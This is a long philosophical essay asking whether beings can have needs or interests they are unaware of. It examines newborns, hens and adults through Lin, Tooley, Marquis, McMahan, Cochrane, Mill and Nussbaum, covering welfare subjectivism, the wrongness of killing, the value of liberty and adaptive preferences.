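Eden Lin uses newborns to test theories of well-being in general. His *Against Welfare Subjectivism* (2017) attacks nearly every existing version of subjectivism. He argues that if a theory is false of newborns, this may be reason enough to reject it, even if its author meant it only for adults.

Lin gives one such argument in *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare*, against theories that make welfare depend on demanding attitudes. One of these theories says that a thing is good for someone only if she values it, which involves believing that it is good. Newborns have no such beliefs, yet many are doing well, so the theory is false of them. Its defender will probably reply that it applies only to people who can value things. Lin then follows one child, Baby, as he grows into such a person.

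Suppose Baby's days contain 9 units of pleasure and 1 of pain (the numbers are invented). If hedonism is the right theory for newborns, his level of welfare is 8. As he grows, his days stay exactly as pleasant. Eventually he becomes able to value things, and from then on the demanding theory applies to him. But for the first month he doesn't value anything. The theory implies that nothing is good for him during that month, so his level is at best 0, although he feels as good as ever. The only change is that he has gained an ability he hasn't used. Lin finds it implausible that this could eliminate his welfare, and concludes that the demanding theory is false of adults too.

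A defender could reply that children start to value things as soon as they are able to, so the empty month never happens. But Lin's argument only requires that such a month be possible, since a theory of welfare should give sensible answers about it. An adult who considered her pleasures and judged them worthless might have some authority over whether they are good for her, but Baby hasn't judged anything.

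The argument is compatible with hedonism and, provided that newborns have desires, with the simple view that satisfying any desire is good for the one who has it. Lin counts Rosati's theory as too sophisticated, and its second condition shows why, since no newborn cares what an ideal version of herself would want.

### How subjectivists can reply

Subjectivists might return to simple desires, but the draft paper *In defence of welfare subjectivism* describes a problem with this, which it credits to Ben Bradley. Suppose a woman's only desire is that her life go badly. If her life is going badly, she is getting what she wants, so it is going well. If it is going well, she isn't getting what she wants, so it is going badly. Subjectivists therefore have reason to appeal to more complex attitudes, which makes it harder for them to account for the welfare of infants.

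The paper's answer is Disjunctive Subjectivism, the view that a person's welfare depends on her judgements about what is intrinsically good or bad for her, or on her desires if she can't make such judgements. The newborn then has a welfare if she has desires, but the standard changes during childhood, and Lin objects to that change. Letting a child's desire for something count until she has judged that thing would make the change more gradual.

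Hedonic subjectivists avoid the change by counting pleasure itself as a favourable attitude, so that whatever someone takes pleasure in is good for her. A newborn who enjoys being held already has the attitude, and she keeps it as she grows up. The measles vaccination is good for her as a means, because measles would make her miserable, and no one has to work out what she would say if she understood virology. Hens can have the same attitude to litter if they take pleasure in dustbathing, so their case doesn't require an adviser either.

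Other philosophers deny that every benefit requires a favourable attitude. Steven Wall and David Sobel argued in 2020 for a hybrid theory with a large subjective component, which they think earlier hybrids made too small. On their view, what resonates with a person matters to her welfare, but some things can benefit her without resonating. On a theory of this type, friendship might do Ned some good even if he never came to care about it, though perhaps much less than it does for someone who cares about his friends.

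## Can a being have an interest in life or liberty without understanding either?

A hen can enjoy a dustbath without knowing what it does for her feathers, but an interest in life or liberty seems to require some understanding. It is hard to see how a being could want to go on living without some idea of itself as something that could die, or care about running its own life if it had never thought of living differently. So some philosophers who accept that sailors needed vitamin C before anyone knew about it have still defended something like the argument from unawareness for life and liberty.

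Suppose a farmer kills a hen painlessly in her sleep. Until then she had litter, space and company, and nothing frightened her that evening. Did he take anything from her? Is the answer different for a human newborn?

### Bentham on killing animals

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, thought the important question about animals was whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Yet he saw no objection to eating them. In a passage quoted in an essay in The Philosopher, he argues that we are better off for eating them and they are no worse off, because they have none of our "long-protracted anticipations of future misery".

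Bentham is right that a being that doesn't expect to die can't dread it. A prisoner awaiting execution may suffer for months in a way that a hen never does. But the dread that precedes death is only one of the things that can make dying bad. A man who is poisoned without knowing it and dies in his sleep doesn't dread his death either, yet almost everyone would say he was worse off for it.

Bentham's own hedonism also counts against his view. If pleasure is good for the hen and she would have had two more pleasant years, killing her tonight deprives her of those years. He could reply that the farmer will replace her with another hen who will enjoy life just as much. That might keep the total pleasure the same, but it does not compensate the first hen. To show that she loses nothing, he needs a reason to think that future pleasures don't matter to a being that isn't looking forward to them.

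### Tooley on the right to life

The best-known argument of this kind is about the right to life. Tooley (1972), in *Abortion and Infanticide*, asked what gives a being a serious right to life, and concluded that human fetuses and newborns don't have one, though some adult animals might. In outline, he argues:

1. "A has a right to X" means roughly that A is a subject of experiences, that A can desire X, and that if A does desire X, others have a prima facie duty (one that other considerations can outweigh) not to deprive A of it.
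2. The right to life is a right to continue existing as a subject of experiences and other mental states.
3. So A has a right to life only if A can desire to continue existing as such a subject.
4. To desire something is to desire that some proposition be true, and nobody can do that without the concepts needed to understand the proposition.
5. So A has a right to life only if A has the concept of a continuing subject of experiences and believes that it is one.

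Tooley argues for step 1 from the fact that owners can give permission. If you ask me to smash your watch, smashing it doesn't violate your right to it, so my duty not to smash it seems to depend on what you want. He adds the condition about experiences to exclude machines, such as one that searches for an electrical outlet when its batteries run low. For step 2, he imagines a technology that gives an adult's brain entirely new memories, beliefs and character traits. The body survives, but he thinks the procedure destroys an individual and violates their right to life.

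Many people think it is much worse to torture a newborn kitten for an hour than to kill it painlessly, although they would say the opposite about an adult human. Tooley thinks his view has the merit of explaining why the kitten has no right to life. The kitten has no concept of itself as continuing, so it can't want to continue, but it can presumably want a pain to stop. Step 4 makes even this a little awkward, because wanting a pain to stop should require a concept of pain. If a kitten can have that concept, or can want a pain to stop without it, concepts limit desires less strictly than step 4 suggests.

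Tooley also saw that people can have a right to something they don't currently want. A temporarily depressed man tells his psychiatrist that he wishes he were dead, and the psychiatrist kills him. Someone kills a sleeper, who arguably has no desires at that moment. Someone conditions a person to want slavery and then enslaves him. All three acts seem to violate the victim's rights. On Tooley's revised account, others can violate A's right to X if A wants X, or if A would want it now were A not emotionally unbalanced, temporarily unconscious or conditioned to want the opposite. He admitted that he wasn't sure exactly how to formulate this.

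With these exceptions, Tooley no longer requires an actual desire to live. He still requires the concepts that such a desire would involve, which the sleeper and the depressed man have and the newborn doesn't. Marquis (1989), in *Why Abortion is Immoral*, objects that drugged or indoctrinated people may be incapable of caring about a thing and still have a right to it. Tooley has a fair answer at least for the sleeper, who keeps the concepts while asleep, just as a sleeping chess player still knows how the bishop moves.

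Marquis also uses an example from John C. Stevens, in which a woman may have a right to a medical procedure because her insurance covers it, even if she can't conceive what the procedure involves. Tooley could reply that she can at least want whatever treatment her policy covers, just as Anson's sailors could want a cure. But a newborn can't want to stay alive, however staying alive is described, so these examples don't refute Tooley's claim about newborns.

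A child who inherits an estate is closer to the newborn, since she may be too young to want it under any description. Tooley is inclined to say that she doesn't yet have a right to the estate but will have one when she is mature, and that nobody else has one until then. This is an unusual view of inheritance, and it doesn't explain what would be wrong with killing a newborn. If someone burns down the house, the adult she becomes will have a complaint, but killing her would prevent that adult from ever existing.

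Tooley argues that a newborn doesn't have a right to life just because she will normally acquire the concept of herself. He imagines a chemical that would make a kitten grow into a cat with the mind of an adult human, and thinks it wouldn't be seriously wrong to kill a newborn kitten instead of injecting it. He also holds that, if the motives are the same and acting takes little effort, there is no moral difference between stopping a process and declining to start it. So if somebody injected a kitten by accident, it wouldn't be seriously wrong to kill it before its new mind developed. A human fetus or newborn has the same kind of potential as the injected kitten, so Tooley concludes that its potential can't give it a right to life either. Anyone who thinks that interfering is worse than failing to help will reject the comparison.

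In an abstract of the paper, Tooley calls his conclusion about fetuses and infants tentative, because research on the developing brain might change it. But the most disputable part of the argument is step 1, the philosophical claim that ties rights to desires. Someone who thinks rights protect interests can reject that claim and then ask whether a newborn has an interest in living.

### Something to live for

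Ruth Cigman argued in 1981 that death is not a misfortune for animals. She relied on Bernard Williams's distinction between two kinds of desire. Some desires assume that one will be alive, such as the desire to eat next week of someone who expects to be alive then. Others, which Williams called categorical desires, can give a person a reason to stay alive, such as a woman's desire to finish her novel or see her daughter grow up.

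Cigman held that death is a misfortune only for a being capable of categorical desires. She thought this capacity requires concepts that animals lack, such as long-term possibilities and life as something valuable. If Cigman is right, the farmer's hen may have wanted food and warmth, but she had no desire that gave her a reason to go on living, so her death wasn't a misfortune for her.

But a desire can give someone a reason to stay alive without being about life. The novelist may never think about death while she works. A broody hen sits on her eggs for about three weeks, and killing her on the tenth day seems to defeat some sort of aim. Cigman could reply that the hen responds only to the warm eggs beneath her and has no thought of chicks. That reply is plausible for a hen, but it is less plausible that a wolf carrying meat back to her den has no thought of her pups.

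Newborns are a more serious problem for this view. They lack even the capacity for projects, so Cigman's condition implies that a newborn's death is not a misfortune for the newborn. The measles vaccination would still spare an infant pain and her parents grief. But if she was too young for categorical desires, preventing her death would not spare her a misfortune. Some philosophers may accept this, but most parents would find it hard to believe.

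### Does a harm have to be noticed?

People doubt that a painless death harms a hen partly because she will never notice it. Cochrane treats this as an important difference between death and suffering, since being in pain feels like something and being dead doesn't. But the same is true for humans, so if a harm had to be noticed, the man with the poisoned cocoa would not have been harmed either.

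Thomas Nagel's 1970 essay *Death* describes a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back but are always polite to his face. He never finds out and never suffers for it, but Nagel thinks he is unfortunate all the same. Nagel says the natural view is that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because betrayal is bad, not the other way around.

On most theories of well-being other than strict hedonism, the case shows that a person can be harmed without noticing it. A strict hedonist will say that the man's life is going as well for him as it would if his friends were loyal, and that we pity him because we imagine him finding out.

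The man in Nagel's example wants loyal friends and doesn't have them, so Tooley and Cigman could accept everything Nagel says about him and still deny that harm is possible without any relevant desire. In another of Nagel's cases, which is closer to the hen's, an intelligent adult suffers a brain injury that leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. His carers satisfy his simple desires, and he doesn't mind his condition. Most people would still call the injury a terrible misfortune for him, though nothing he now wants is missing. But he once wanted a different life, and we measure his loss against the life he had. The hen never had another life, so his case can't settle whether she can be harmed without a relevant desire.

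### Marquis on losing a future

Marquis begins with the claim, which everyone accepts, that it is wrong to kill an adult like you. He argues that it is wrong mainly because you would lose all the experiences, activities, projects and enjoyments that would have made up your future. These include things you don't value now but would have come to value later. For example, a man killed at twenty who finds gardens dull may lose thirty years of gardening that he would have enjoyed.

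He thinks this explains why killing is among the worst of crimes, and why people with a fatal illness regard their early death as a great loss. It also explains why killing an infant is wrong, without requiring her to have any concept of a future.

The main rival to his explanation is that killing is wrong because it frustrates a strong desire to live. He points out that it is also wrong to kill people who are asleep, tired of life or suicidal. He also objects that we want to live because we value the good things in life. If death were bad only because we wanted to live, we could make it harmless by getting rid of the desire. A pill that removed a healthy young woman's wish to go on living but changed nothing else might remove her fear of death, but it would be absurd to say that dying the next day would then not harm her.

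This argument resembles Nagel's point about betrayal. Both philosophers think that the desire, or the unhappiness, is a response to something already good or bad. An informed-desire theorist could reply that the pill changes what the woman wants now but not what she would want if she thought clearly.

Marquis wrote the paper to argue against abortion. He says a typical fetus has the same kind of future as an infant or an adult. If losing such a future is enough to make killing an adult seriously wrong, it also makes abortion seriously wrong, except in rare cases. He sets aside some cases, such as abortion after rape or when pregnancy threatens the woman's life. He says the argument does not condemn contraception, because before conception no particular individual exists to lose a future. It also does not condemn all euthanasia, since someone who faces only pain and despair may have no valuable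 future to lose.

Marquis's argument is less definite about hens. He allows that some mammals may have futures enough like ours to make killing them seriously wrong, but he doesn't say what the resemblance would have to be. *Abortion, persons and futures of value* quotes a critic, Gerald Paske, who thinks any account of it must appeal to persons, because only they can conceive of a distant future with themselves in it and deliberately shape it. If Paske is right, an interest in life would again depend on having certain concepts. But Marquis can reply that the ability to plan a future makes death worse for adults, and that death can still harm those who lack it. Someone who has planned a holiday for months may lose more when it is cancelled than a child who knew nothing about it, but the child also loses the time at the beach.

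A related criticism concerns what makes a future *yours*. *The Value of Unrealized Possibilities* (Landes Taylor, 2009) explains that Peter McInerney thought a fetus is too weakly related to its later life to have a future like ours, whereas an adult's mental life connects him with his future. This criticism requires some connection between the mind the fetus has now and the mind that will enjoy the good things later, but it doesn't require the fetus to understand anything.

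### Boonin's corrected desires

David Boonin, in *A Defense of Abortion* (2002), argued that an account based on desire can avoid Marquis's objections with two changes. The first is to count desires that people have but aren't thinking about. A woman who is asleep, or busy with a crossword, still has a dispositional desire to live. The second is to count what people would want if they were well informed and nothing distorted their judgement, much as informed-desire theories do. A suicidal teenager may then have an ideal desire to live, even though he says he wants to die.

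Newborns also qualify on Boonin's account, as the anti-abortion group Secular Pro-Life explains. A newborn presumably has no concept of her future, and so no actual desire to preserve it. But she would want to preserve it if she were fully informed, which would require her to be much more sophisticated than she is. Boonin starts from desires, like Tooley, but reaches the opposite conclusion about newborns because he considers what they would want if they had the concept they lack. He doesn't need to work out what else a fully informed newborn would want, because almost any other desire would require her to be alive.

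Boonin does not extend this to most fetuses. Beckwith writes in *Defending Abortion Philosophically* that Boonin thinks a fetus acquires a right to life when it develops organised cortical brain activity, between 25 and 32 weeks after conception. Before then it has no desires, so there are none to correct. Critics ask why this should matter. If we may imagine a newborn with concepts she has never had, perhaps we may imagine a fetus with desires it has never had. Boonin's defenders can answer that correcting a being's desires keeps the result tied to what that being cares about, whereas inventing desires for it does not.

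Beckwith, who opposes abortion, tests the view with an imaginary man called Bob. An accident puts Bob in a coma and permanently erases his memories, skills and other knowledge. He will wake in nine months and have to learn everything again. Boonin accepts that his position doesn't imply that a person in this condition has the same right to life as you or I. He adds that critics can't simply assume that killing such a person is seriously immoral. Secular Pro-Life raises a similar case about Alice, a baby born in a temporary coma who has never been conscious. Anyone sure that killing Bob or Alice would be wrong has a reason to reject Boonin's account, but someone who isn't sure can say that these cases are too similar to the disputed one to decide it.

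Whether abortion is permissible depends on more than the fetus's right to life. Following Judith Jarvis Thomson, Boonin argues that even a being with a right to life has no right to use someone else's body against her will. Beckwith disputes this, and Tooley doubted that such a defence of abortion would succeed. Marquis assumes without argument that the permissibility of abortion depends on what kind of being the fetus is.

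### McMahan on ties to one's future

Jeff McMahan's view lies between these positions. In *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan (2002) defends the permissibility of abortion without requiring a desire or a concept. As Cochrane explains, McMahan thinks the strength of an interest in a future good depends on how much good there will be and how strongly the individual is psychologically connected to the future self who will receive it. These connections include memories of earlier experiences, desires that are later satisfied, and lasting beliefs and character traits.

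McMahan illustrates this with a twenty-year-old whose disease will kill her in five years. A treatment would give her a long and happy life, but it would also erase her memories and completely change her character. Many people would hesitate to take it, even though it offers far more years. If they are right to hesitate, it matters how closely the person who would enjoy those years is connected to the one who must decide.

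To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose we multiply the good in a future by the strength of the connection, which runs from 0 to 1. A woman of twenty-five with 100 units of good ahead of her and a connection of 0.8 has an interest in living of strength 80. A newborn with 130 units and a connection of 0.1 has an interest of strength 13, and a hen with 2 units and a connection of 0.2 has an interest of strength 0.4. All three have some interest in staying alive, whether or not they know it.

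Weak connections to her future self reduce a newborn's interest in living, but it still matters to protect the health of the adult she will probably become. Her claim to a vaccine that will protect her when she is forty isn't weak, because if she lives, there will be a woman of forty with a strong interest in not being ill, and we can take that woman into account now. No such woman will exist if the newborn dies.

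Cochrane accepts that connections matter, but objects to measuring the total good in a future. A baby may grow up to write poetry and a dog won't, but the dog's pleasures may be worth as much to the dog as poetry is to the poet, and interests concern what is good *for* the individual. He still thinks continued life is worth more to most adult humans, because they enjoy looking forward to things and have projects to complete. A depressed man who enjoys nothing and plans nothing usually still has a strong interest in living, because he can be wrong about what is good for him.

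This leaves animals with a weak interest in continued life. Cochrane thinks it is still strong enough to give them a right not to be killed in experiments. Human babies and people with severe mental disabilities also have weak connections to their futures, and he thinks it is unacceptable to kill them for research, even painlessly. He concludes that we can't treat an equally weak interest as negligible in an animal.

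The essay in The Philosopher opposes making an interest in living depend on connections to the distant future. It imagines Fred, who has advanced dementia and enjoys every second of his life but never thinks beyond the next one. Nobody would take his organs to save a brilliant mathematician. The essay argues that if Sara can remember one minute back and plan one minute ahead, it would be arbitrary to say that she has an interest in living and Fred doesn't, or to set the threshold at some number of seconds in between. It concludes that any sentient being has an interest in reaching its next moment of consciousness.

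The argument about seconds is weaker than it looks, because we can tell a bearded man from a clean-shaven one without knowing exactly when stubble becomes a beard, as Beckwith points out in another context. McMahan's account also doesn't need a cut-off for having an interest at all, because it lets interests vary in strength. The case of Fred is a better objection to Cigman, since he seems to lose something by dying even though he has no long-term desires.

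### Does a hen have an interest in liberty?

Cochrane is much less willing to grant animals an interest in liberty. He imagines scientists who anaesthetise a woman in her sleep, use her in an experiment and return her to bed. She feels nothing, remembers nothing and suffers no later effects. Most people would still think the scientists had wronged her. Cochrane agrees, because he thinks she has an interest in leading a life she chooses for herself. So he thinks a loss of liberty can harm a person who doesn't notice it.

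Cochrane denies that the same experiment would harm most animals, because they can't reflect on their ends and revise them. A hen can choose between two heaps of grain, but he describes animals like her as "locked into" their ends. He leaves open whether great apes and whales are exceptions.

On this view, confinement harms animals only when it causes suffering, such as cramp, sores or boredom. Cochrane also rejects the suggestion that animals need freedom to fulfil their biological ends. A kangaroo's biological end might be to have as many healthy offspring as possible, and a zoo could help with that. Some natural behaviour, such as fighting rivals, may make an animal a better specimen of its kind while making its life worse.

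Human babies can't reflect on their ends either, so Cochrane accepts that painless and harmless experiments on them could sometimes be permissible if their families had no objection. He points out that parents already dress babies up to amuse themselves, and nobody thinks this violates the babies' freedom.

More than thirty years earlier, Rachels had argued for the opposite conclusion in *Do Animals Have a Right to Liberty?* (1976). He took a right that humans have, asked what justifies it, and checked whether the justification also covers animals. Rabbits share the right not to be tortured, because they can feel pain, but not the right to freedom of worship, because they can't worship. To apply this test to liberty, he first had to reject definitions on which only rational agents can be free. A bird that escapes from its cage is plainly free, so he defined freedom as being able to do as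 one pleases without external constraints.

Rachels then considered two reasons for valuing liberty. One is that people's other interests suffer without it, which is also true of many animals. A pathologist at a Philadelphia zoo found sharply higher rates of heart disease, cancer and ulcers in its animals, and attributed them to the artificial conditions. Animals differ in how much freedom they need. Rachels thought a lion might need its natural habitat, a chicken might do well in a large enclosure, and most insects might need no freedom at all. Cochrane can accept nearly all of this, because it makes liberty a means to health and contentment.

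The other reason is that liberty is good in itself. Rachels argued that if it is, it is good for any animal that can want to act one way rather than another. This is where he and Cochrane disagree. Cochrane thinks that what is good in itself for people is governing their own lives, which requires reflection, while Rachels thinks doing as one pleases may be enough.

Rachels also answered the objection that liberty matters specially to humans because only they can act on their ideas of right and wrong. In experiments published in 1964, rhesus monkeys could get food by pulling a chain that gave another monkey an electric shock. In three series of tests, 6 of 8, 6 of 10 and 13 of 15 monkeys tended to go hungry instead, and one pulled neither of its chains for 12 days. Rachels concluded that monkeys can be compassionate without having the idea that compassion is good. He may be right, but acting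 from compassion isn't the same as deciding what kind of life to lead. The experiments don't show that monkeys can revise their aims, which Cochrane thinks an interest in liberty requires.

More recently, Andreas Schmidt replied to Cochrane directly in *Why Animals Have an Interest in Freedom* (2015). He grants for the sake of argument that freedom is only a means for animals, but thinks it is a special kind of means. We often can't say in advance which option an animal will need, so it helps to leave many open. A keeper might give a hen everything hens are known to want, but that knowledge could be incomplete, and this hen may want something else next month. If she is free to move around, she can find it without the keeper having to think of it first. So freedom in general can be worth protecting even if no one can name the particular good it will bring.

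In *Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty*, Valéry Giroux (2016) rejects the claim that only autonomous beings have an interest in liberty itself. On her view, animals that have desires and act on them have an interest in being free from interference by others, even if they cannot reflect on those desires.

The difference between these positions shows in the case of two hens whose fields are identical except for their gates, one open and the other locked. Neither hen ever goes near the gate, and their lives are equally pleasant. Cochrane would say that the locked gate takes nothing from the second hen. Schmidt can agree that it did no harm as things turned out, but still object that it took away a safeguard. If liberty is good in itself for a hen, the second hen was worse off than the first throughout, even though she never found out.

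People's reactions to human cases don't settle the matter. Parents strap a toddler into a pushchair when he would rather walk, and most people see nothing wrong with that unless it distresses him or limits his exercise. This fits Cochrane's view. But suppose a woman with severe dementia starts towards the garden every afternoon, and her carer turns her round for no reason and sits her in front of a television programme she enjoys just as much. Many people would object even if she never became upset. Perhaps they object because of the person she used to be, or because, as Giroux would say, getting to do what she wants is good for her in itself.

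### Concepts, desires and capacities

These philosophers differ in what they say the animal or infant is missing. Bentham says the hen has no thought of her death. Tooley says a newborn lacks a concept of herself and therefore can't have a certain desire. Cigman requires a desire that gives a being something to live for, and thinks animals lack the concepts for it. Boonin says an early fetus has no desires, but he doesn't count a newborn's missing concepts against her. McMahan asks about memory, foresight and other ties between a being now and the same being later. Cochrane asks whether a being has the capacity to choose its own ends.

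The example of breathing is most damaging to arguments from missing concepts. A newborn needs oxygen without having a concept of it. She has no concept of next week either, but next week's milk and warmth will be good for her. So the lack of a concept doesn't show that she has no interest in living. Tooley can partly avoid this problem because his conclusion is about rights. He could grant that she has an interest in living and still deny that she has a right to life, but his argument would then depend entirely on his claim that rights require the ability to desire.

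The example doesn't settle arguments from missing desires, because it is compatible with subjectivism about well-being.

An argument from a missing capacity is different again, provided a being must have that capacity to benefit from the good. The bacterium that causes tetanus has no need for oxygen because it can't use it and is poisoned by it. Whether it knows what oxygen is makes no difference. A rabbit has no interest in freedom of worship for a similar reason. Cochrane's claim about liberty has the same form, so pointing out that hens, like sailors, can need things they have never thought of doesn't answer it. A critic has to show that a hen can benefit from liberty itself without being able to reflect on her ends.

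## How far does a reasoning agent's own judgement settle what it needs?

Unlike a hen, an adult human can say what she needs and give her reasons. If she is well informed, thinks clearly and says she doesn't need something, it seems presumptuous to tell her that she does. So perhaps the argument from unawareness works for agents like her, even though it fails for hens and infants.

The best-known case for trusting such agents comes from Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), he gives two reasons for letting adults decide matters that affect only themselves. The first is that nobody else, except people strongly attached to a man, has much at stake in how his life goes. The second is that even the most ordinary people have means of knowing their own feelings and circumstances "immeasurably surpassing" anyone else's. Anyone who overrules them has to rely on generalisations, which may be false or, even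 if true, may not fit the case.

Suppose a social worker believes that old people need company and wants to move a widower into a shared house. She may be right about most old people. But the widower knows that he sleeps badly with strangers nearby, that a neighbour looks in every morning and that he would miss his own kitchen. She doesn't know any of this and may not think to ask.

Mill trusts majorities even less on such matters. He thinks public opinion is usually right about conduct that affects other people, because people only have to judge how that conduct would affect themselves. But he thinks a majority deciding what is good for a minority is as likely to be wrong as right, and often considers only its own tastes.

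People can still be wrong about their own good. Mill lets others advise a man, warn him and even press their advice on him, and he expects the man to make mistakes anyway. But Mill thinks these mistakes do far less harm than letting others force on him what they consider good for him. Mill is writing about adults with ordinary understanding, so his argument doesn't cover the infant and her vaccination.

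According to McLeod's account of thirst, people are authorities on their symptoms but not on what those symptoms indicate. Mill's appeal to self-knowledge is therefore much stronger for the need for company or quiet than for the need for vitamins.

### Knowing a need and ranking it low

People can also disagree with others about how much a need matters. In Griffin's example, scholars can have either exercise equipment or a library extension, and only the equipment meets a need. Griffin thinks it would be odd to say that anyone is obliged to give them the equipment when they value the extension more. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thinks the scholars should decide how to weigh their needs against other parts of their well-being, because it is their own well-being.

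The scholars may know that they need exercise. If one of them develops heart trouble after twenty years at a desk, he will still have needed exercise, even though he was entitled to choose the library. So the case supports letting people rank their needs, but not the view that a need disappears when someone ranks it low.

Critics of distributing goods by need worry that an outside body would have to decide what everyone needs, which invites paternalism and abuse. But letting people decide for themselves creates a different problem when someone else is paying. In 1975, T. M. Scanlon described a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Even if he cares more about the monument than about food, he has a stronger claim to other people's help in getting enough to eat. Griffin's conclusion is easiest to accept if the scholars are deciding how to spend a budget they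 already have. If they are asking strangers for money, the difference between a need and an informed desire seems to matter again.

### Socrates on what tyrants want

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates argues that people can be wrong even about what they want. Polus, who teaches rhetoric, envies despots because they can kill, banish or rob anyone they like. Socrates answers that despots do what they think best but not what they want. His argument runs roughly as follows:

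1. When someone does one thing for the sake of another, he wants the second thing and not the first. People who take medicine want to be healthy, and merchants who risk a sea voyage want to get rich.
2. A despot who kills or banishes someone does it because he thinks it will be better for himself.
3. So what the despot wants is his own good.
4. If the killing is actually bad for him, he has done what he thought best but not what he wanted.

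Step 1 seems too strong, since a patient can want the medicine as a means to health. Step 3 is also ambiguous. "His own good" could mean what the despot considers good or what really is good for him, and Socrates needs the second meaning. In the ordinary sense of "want", in which what people want depends on how they think of it, the despot does want his rival dead. Socrates uses the word more as Hunter does, so that people can be ignorant of what they want.

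Polus isn't persuaded. He mentions Archelaus, who murdered his uncle, his cousin and his seven-year-old half-brother to become ruler of Macedonia, and who seemed to be doing very well. Socrates says he can't tell whether a man is happy without knowing how educated and just he is. If Archelaus was unjust, on Socrates's view he was wretched, whatever he himself thought.

Mill reasons in nearly the same way about a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, Mill says, anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and "he does not desire to fall into ...". But this man already agrees with his rescuer that drowning is bad. He needs to learn only one fact, that the bridge is unsafe, and he will presumably be grateful when he does. Socrates has to convince the despot that he is wrong about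 what makes life good, and the despot can listen to everything Socrates has to say and still want to kill his rival.

Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that rulers who claim to know what people "really" want can use the claim to ignore what people say. Mill's example is less open to this abuse because it is easy to check: tell the man about the bridge and see what he does. Mill also permits stopping him only when the harm is certain. If the bridge is merely risky, only the traveller can judge whether crossing is worth the risk, so others should warn him and then let him go. Mill makes exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too agitated or absorbed to think.

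### Being wrong and being overruled

These examples raise the question of whether the agent is right about what it needs, and the separate question of whether anyone may overrule it. People often treat these as one question.

An agent can reason well and still be wrong about its own good. Mogensen imagines Stan, a lawyer who thrives on his work and on the noise of a big city. Stan sincerely believes that he would be better off in a small town near his family and friends. His beliefs are coherent, and he knows what small-town life is like. But whenever he visits, he becomes glum and finds it harder and harder to get out of bed. Mogensen thinks Stan is mistaken. An objective-list theorist might say that being near his family would still benefit him, but anyone who thinks that a good must resonate with the person it benefits will probably agree with Mogensen. Stan's case also counts a little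 against Mill, because his sister might notice the pattern before he does, even though he has better access to his own moods than anyone else.

It doesn't follow that his sister may cancel the sale of a house he has decided to buy. Mogensen borrows Warren Quinn's distinction between the morality of humanity, which concerns promoting others' welfare, and the morality of respect, under which rational agents have the authority to run their own lives, even imprudently. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) describes a husband who changes his wife's restaurant order while she is in the restroom because he thinks she should have chosen something healthier. That can be wrong even if the meal does her no harm, and presumably even if he is right about her diet.

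An adult's judgement about her needs is evidence of what she needs, and it limits what others may do to her. A hen's preference for litter is also evidence, but Mogensen finds it plausible that many animals are protected only by the morality of humanity. If hens are among them, overruling a hen is wrong only if it is bad for her. An infant's dislike of injections doesn't limit what her parents may do either, and it isn't good evidence about whether she needs to be vaccinated.

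Whether a competent patient needs treatment is a separate question from whether we may force it on him. People who confuse the two may wrongly infer that he doesn't need it because we may not force it on him, or that we may force it on him because he needs it. The argument from unawareness gets some of its appeal from the first of these inferences. People are rightly reluctant to impose things on an adult who says she is fine, and they can easily mistake that reluctance for a belief that she is fine.

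### Contentment under deprivation

Mill assumes that people know their own feelings and circumstances, but circumstances also shape feelings. Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable in which a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour and that he doesn't want them. Elster called such preferences adaptive. In the typical case, Breakey writes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, people scale back their desires to fit what is probable or at least possible.

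Elster objected that these preferences aren't autonomous. The fox stopped wanting grapes without deciding to or noticing the change, because wanting what he couldn't have was unpleasant. Elster contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum were more concerned with how to tell whether people are doing well. If we measure well-being by how satisfied people are, those who have learned to expect the least may seem to be doing fine. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes this as a widely voiced reason for rejecting accounts of well-being based on happiness. One of Sen's examples was a survey of people near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers said their health was poor or indifferent, but only about one in forty widows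 did. Sen saw little reason to think the widows were healthier. He thought they had learned not to regard their condition as something to complain about.

Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy. She met severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village lacked a reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme to raise awareness, they apparently felt no anger about their physical condition. Afterwards they protested to the local government. They needed food and clean water throughout, so an official would have been wrong to conclude from their earlier silence that they had enough.

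The opposite mistake is to infer suffering from a need. Nussbaum opens a version of the discussion with a passage in which a woman remembers a doctor who was upset by how dirty the women's quarters of a house were and wrongly assumed that the women were in constant distress. To people who think little of themselves, the woman explains, "neglect does not seem unjust, and so it does not cause them pain". The argument from unawareness goes the other way, from the absence of suffering to the absence of a need. The women needed cleaner rooms but didn't mind the dirty ones, so both inferences fail.

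Nussbaum also describes Vasanti, who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti knew that the abuse was painful and bad, but she seems to have thought a woman had to put up with it if she depended on a man and had left her own family to live with his. She did not know that it violated her rights. She later left and now spends much of her time helping other battered women report their cases to the police.

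Calling both stories "adaptive preferences" is a little misleading. The malnourished women may not have realised that anything was wrong with them. Vasanti knew something was wrong, but she saw no alternative and didn't think of it as an injustice. Nothing suggests that she ever preferred being beaten. Staying may have been her best guess about what to do with no income and nowhere to go, especially while she still hoped to have children. If someone had offered her a safe home and a wage during those years, she might have accepted at once, and an observer who called her content would have been wrong.

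### What would show that a preference is adaptive?

A preference is adaptive when a person has it because their options are limited. The fact that someone has few options and doesn't complain doesn't show that their preference is adaptive. People in a valley where only barley grows may simply like barley. Their preference is adaptive only if they like barley because they can't get wheat, and would like it less if they could.

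The most direct evidence comes from changing the options. If wheat arrives and people soon prefer it, their old preference may have been adaptive, or they may have learned what wheat tastes like. Elster suggested telling these apart by reversing the change. Suppose a woman moves from a village to a city and comes to prefer the city. If she has learned something about cities, she should still prefer them after she moves back to the village. If she instead prefers whichever place she lives in, her preferences are probably adapting to her situation.

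It also matters who is listening. A woman who says in front of her husband that she doesn't want a job may be protecting herself. If she says something different to a friend, she was only pretending to have that preference.

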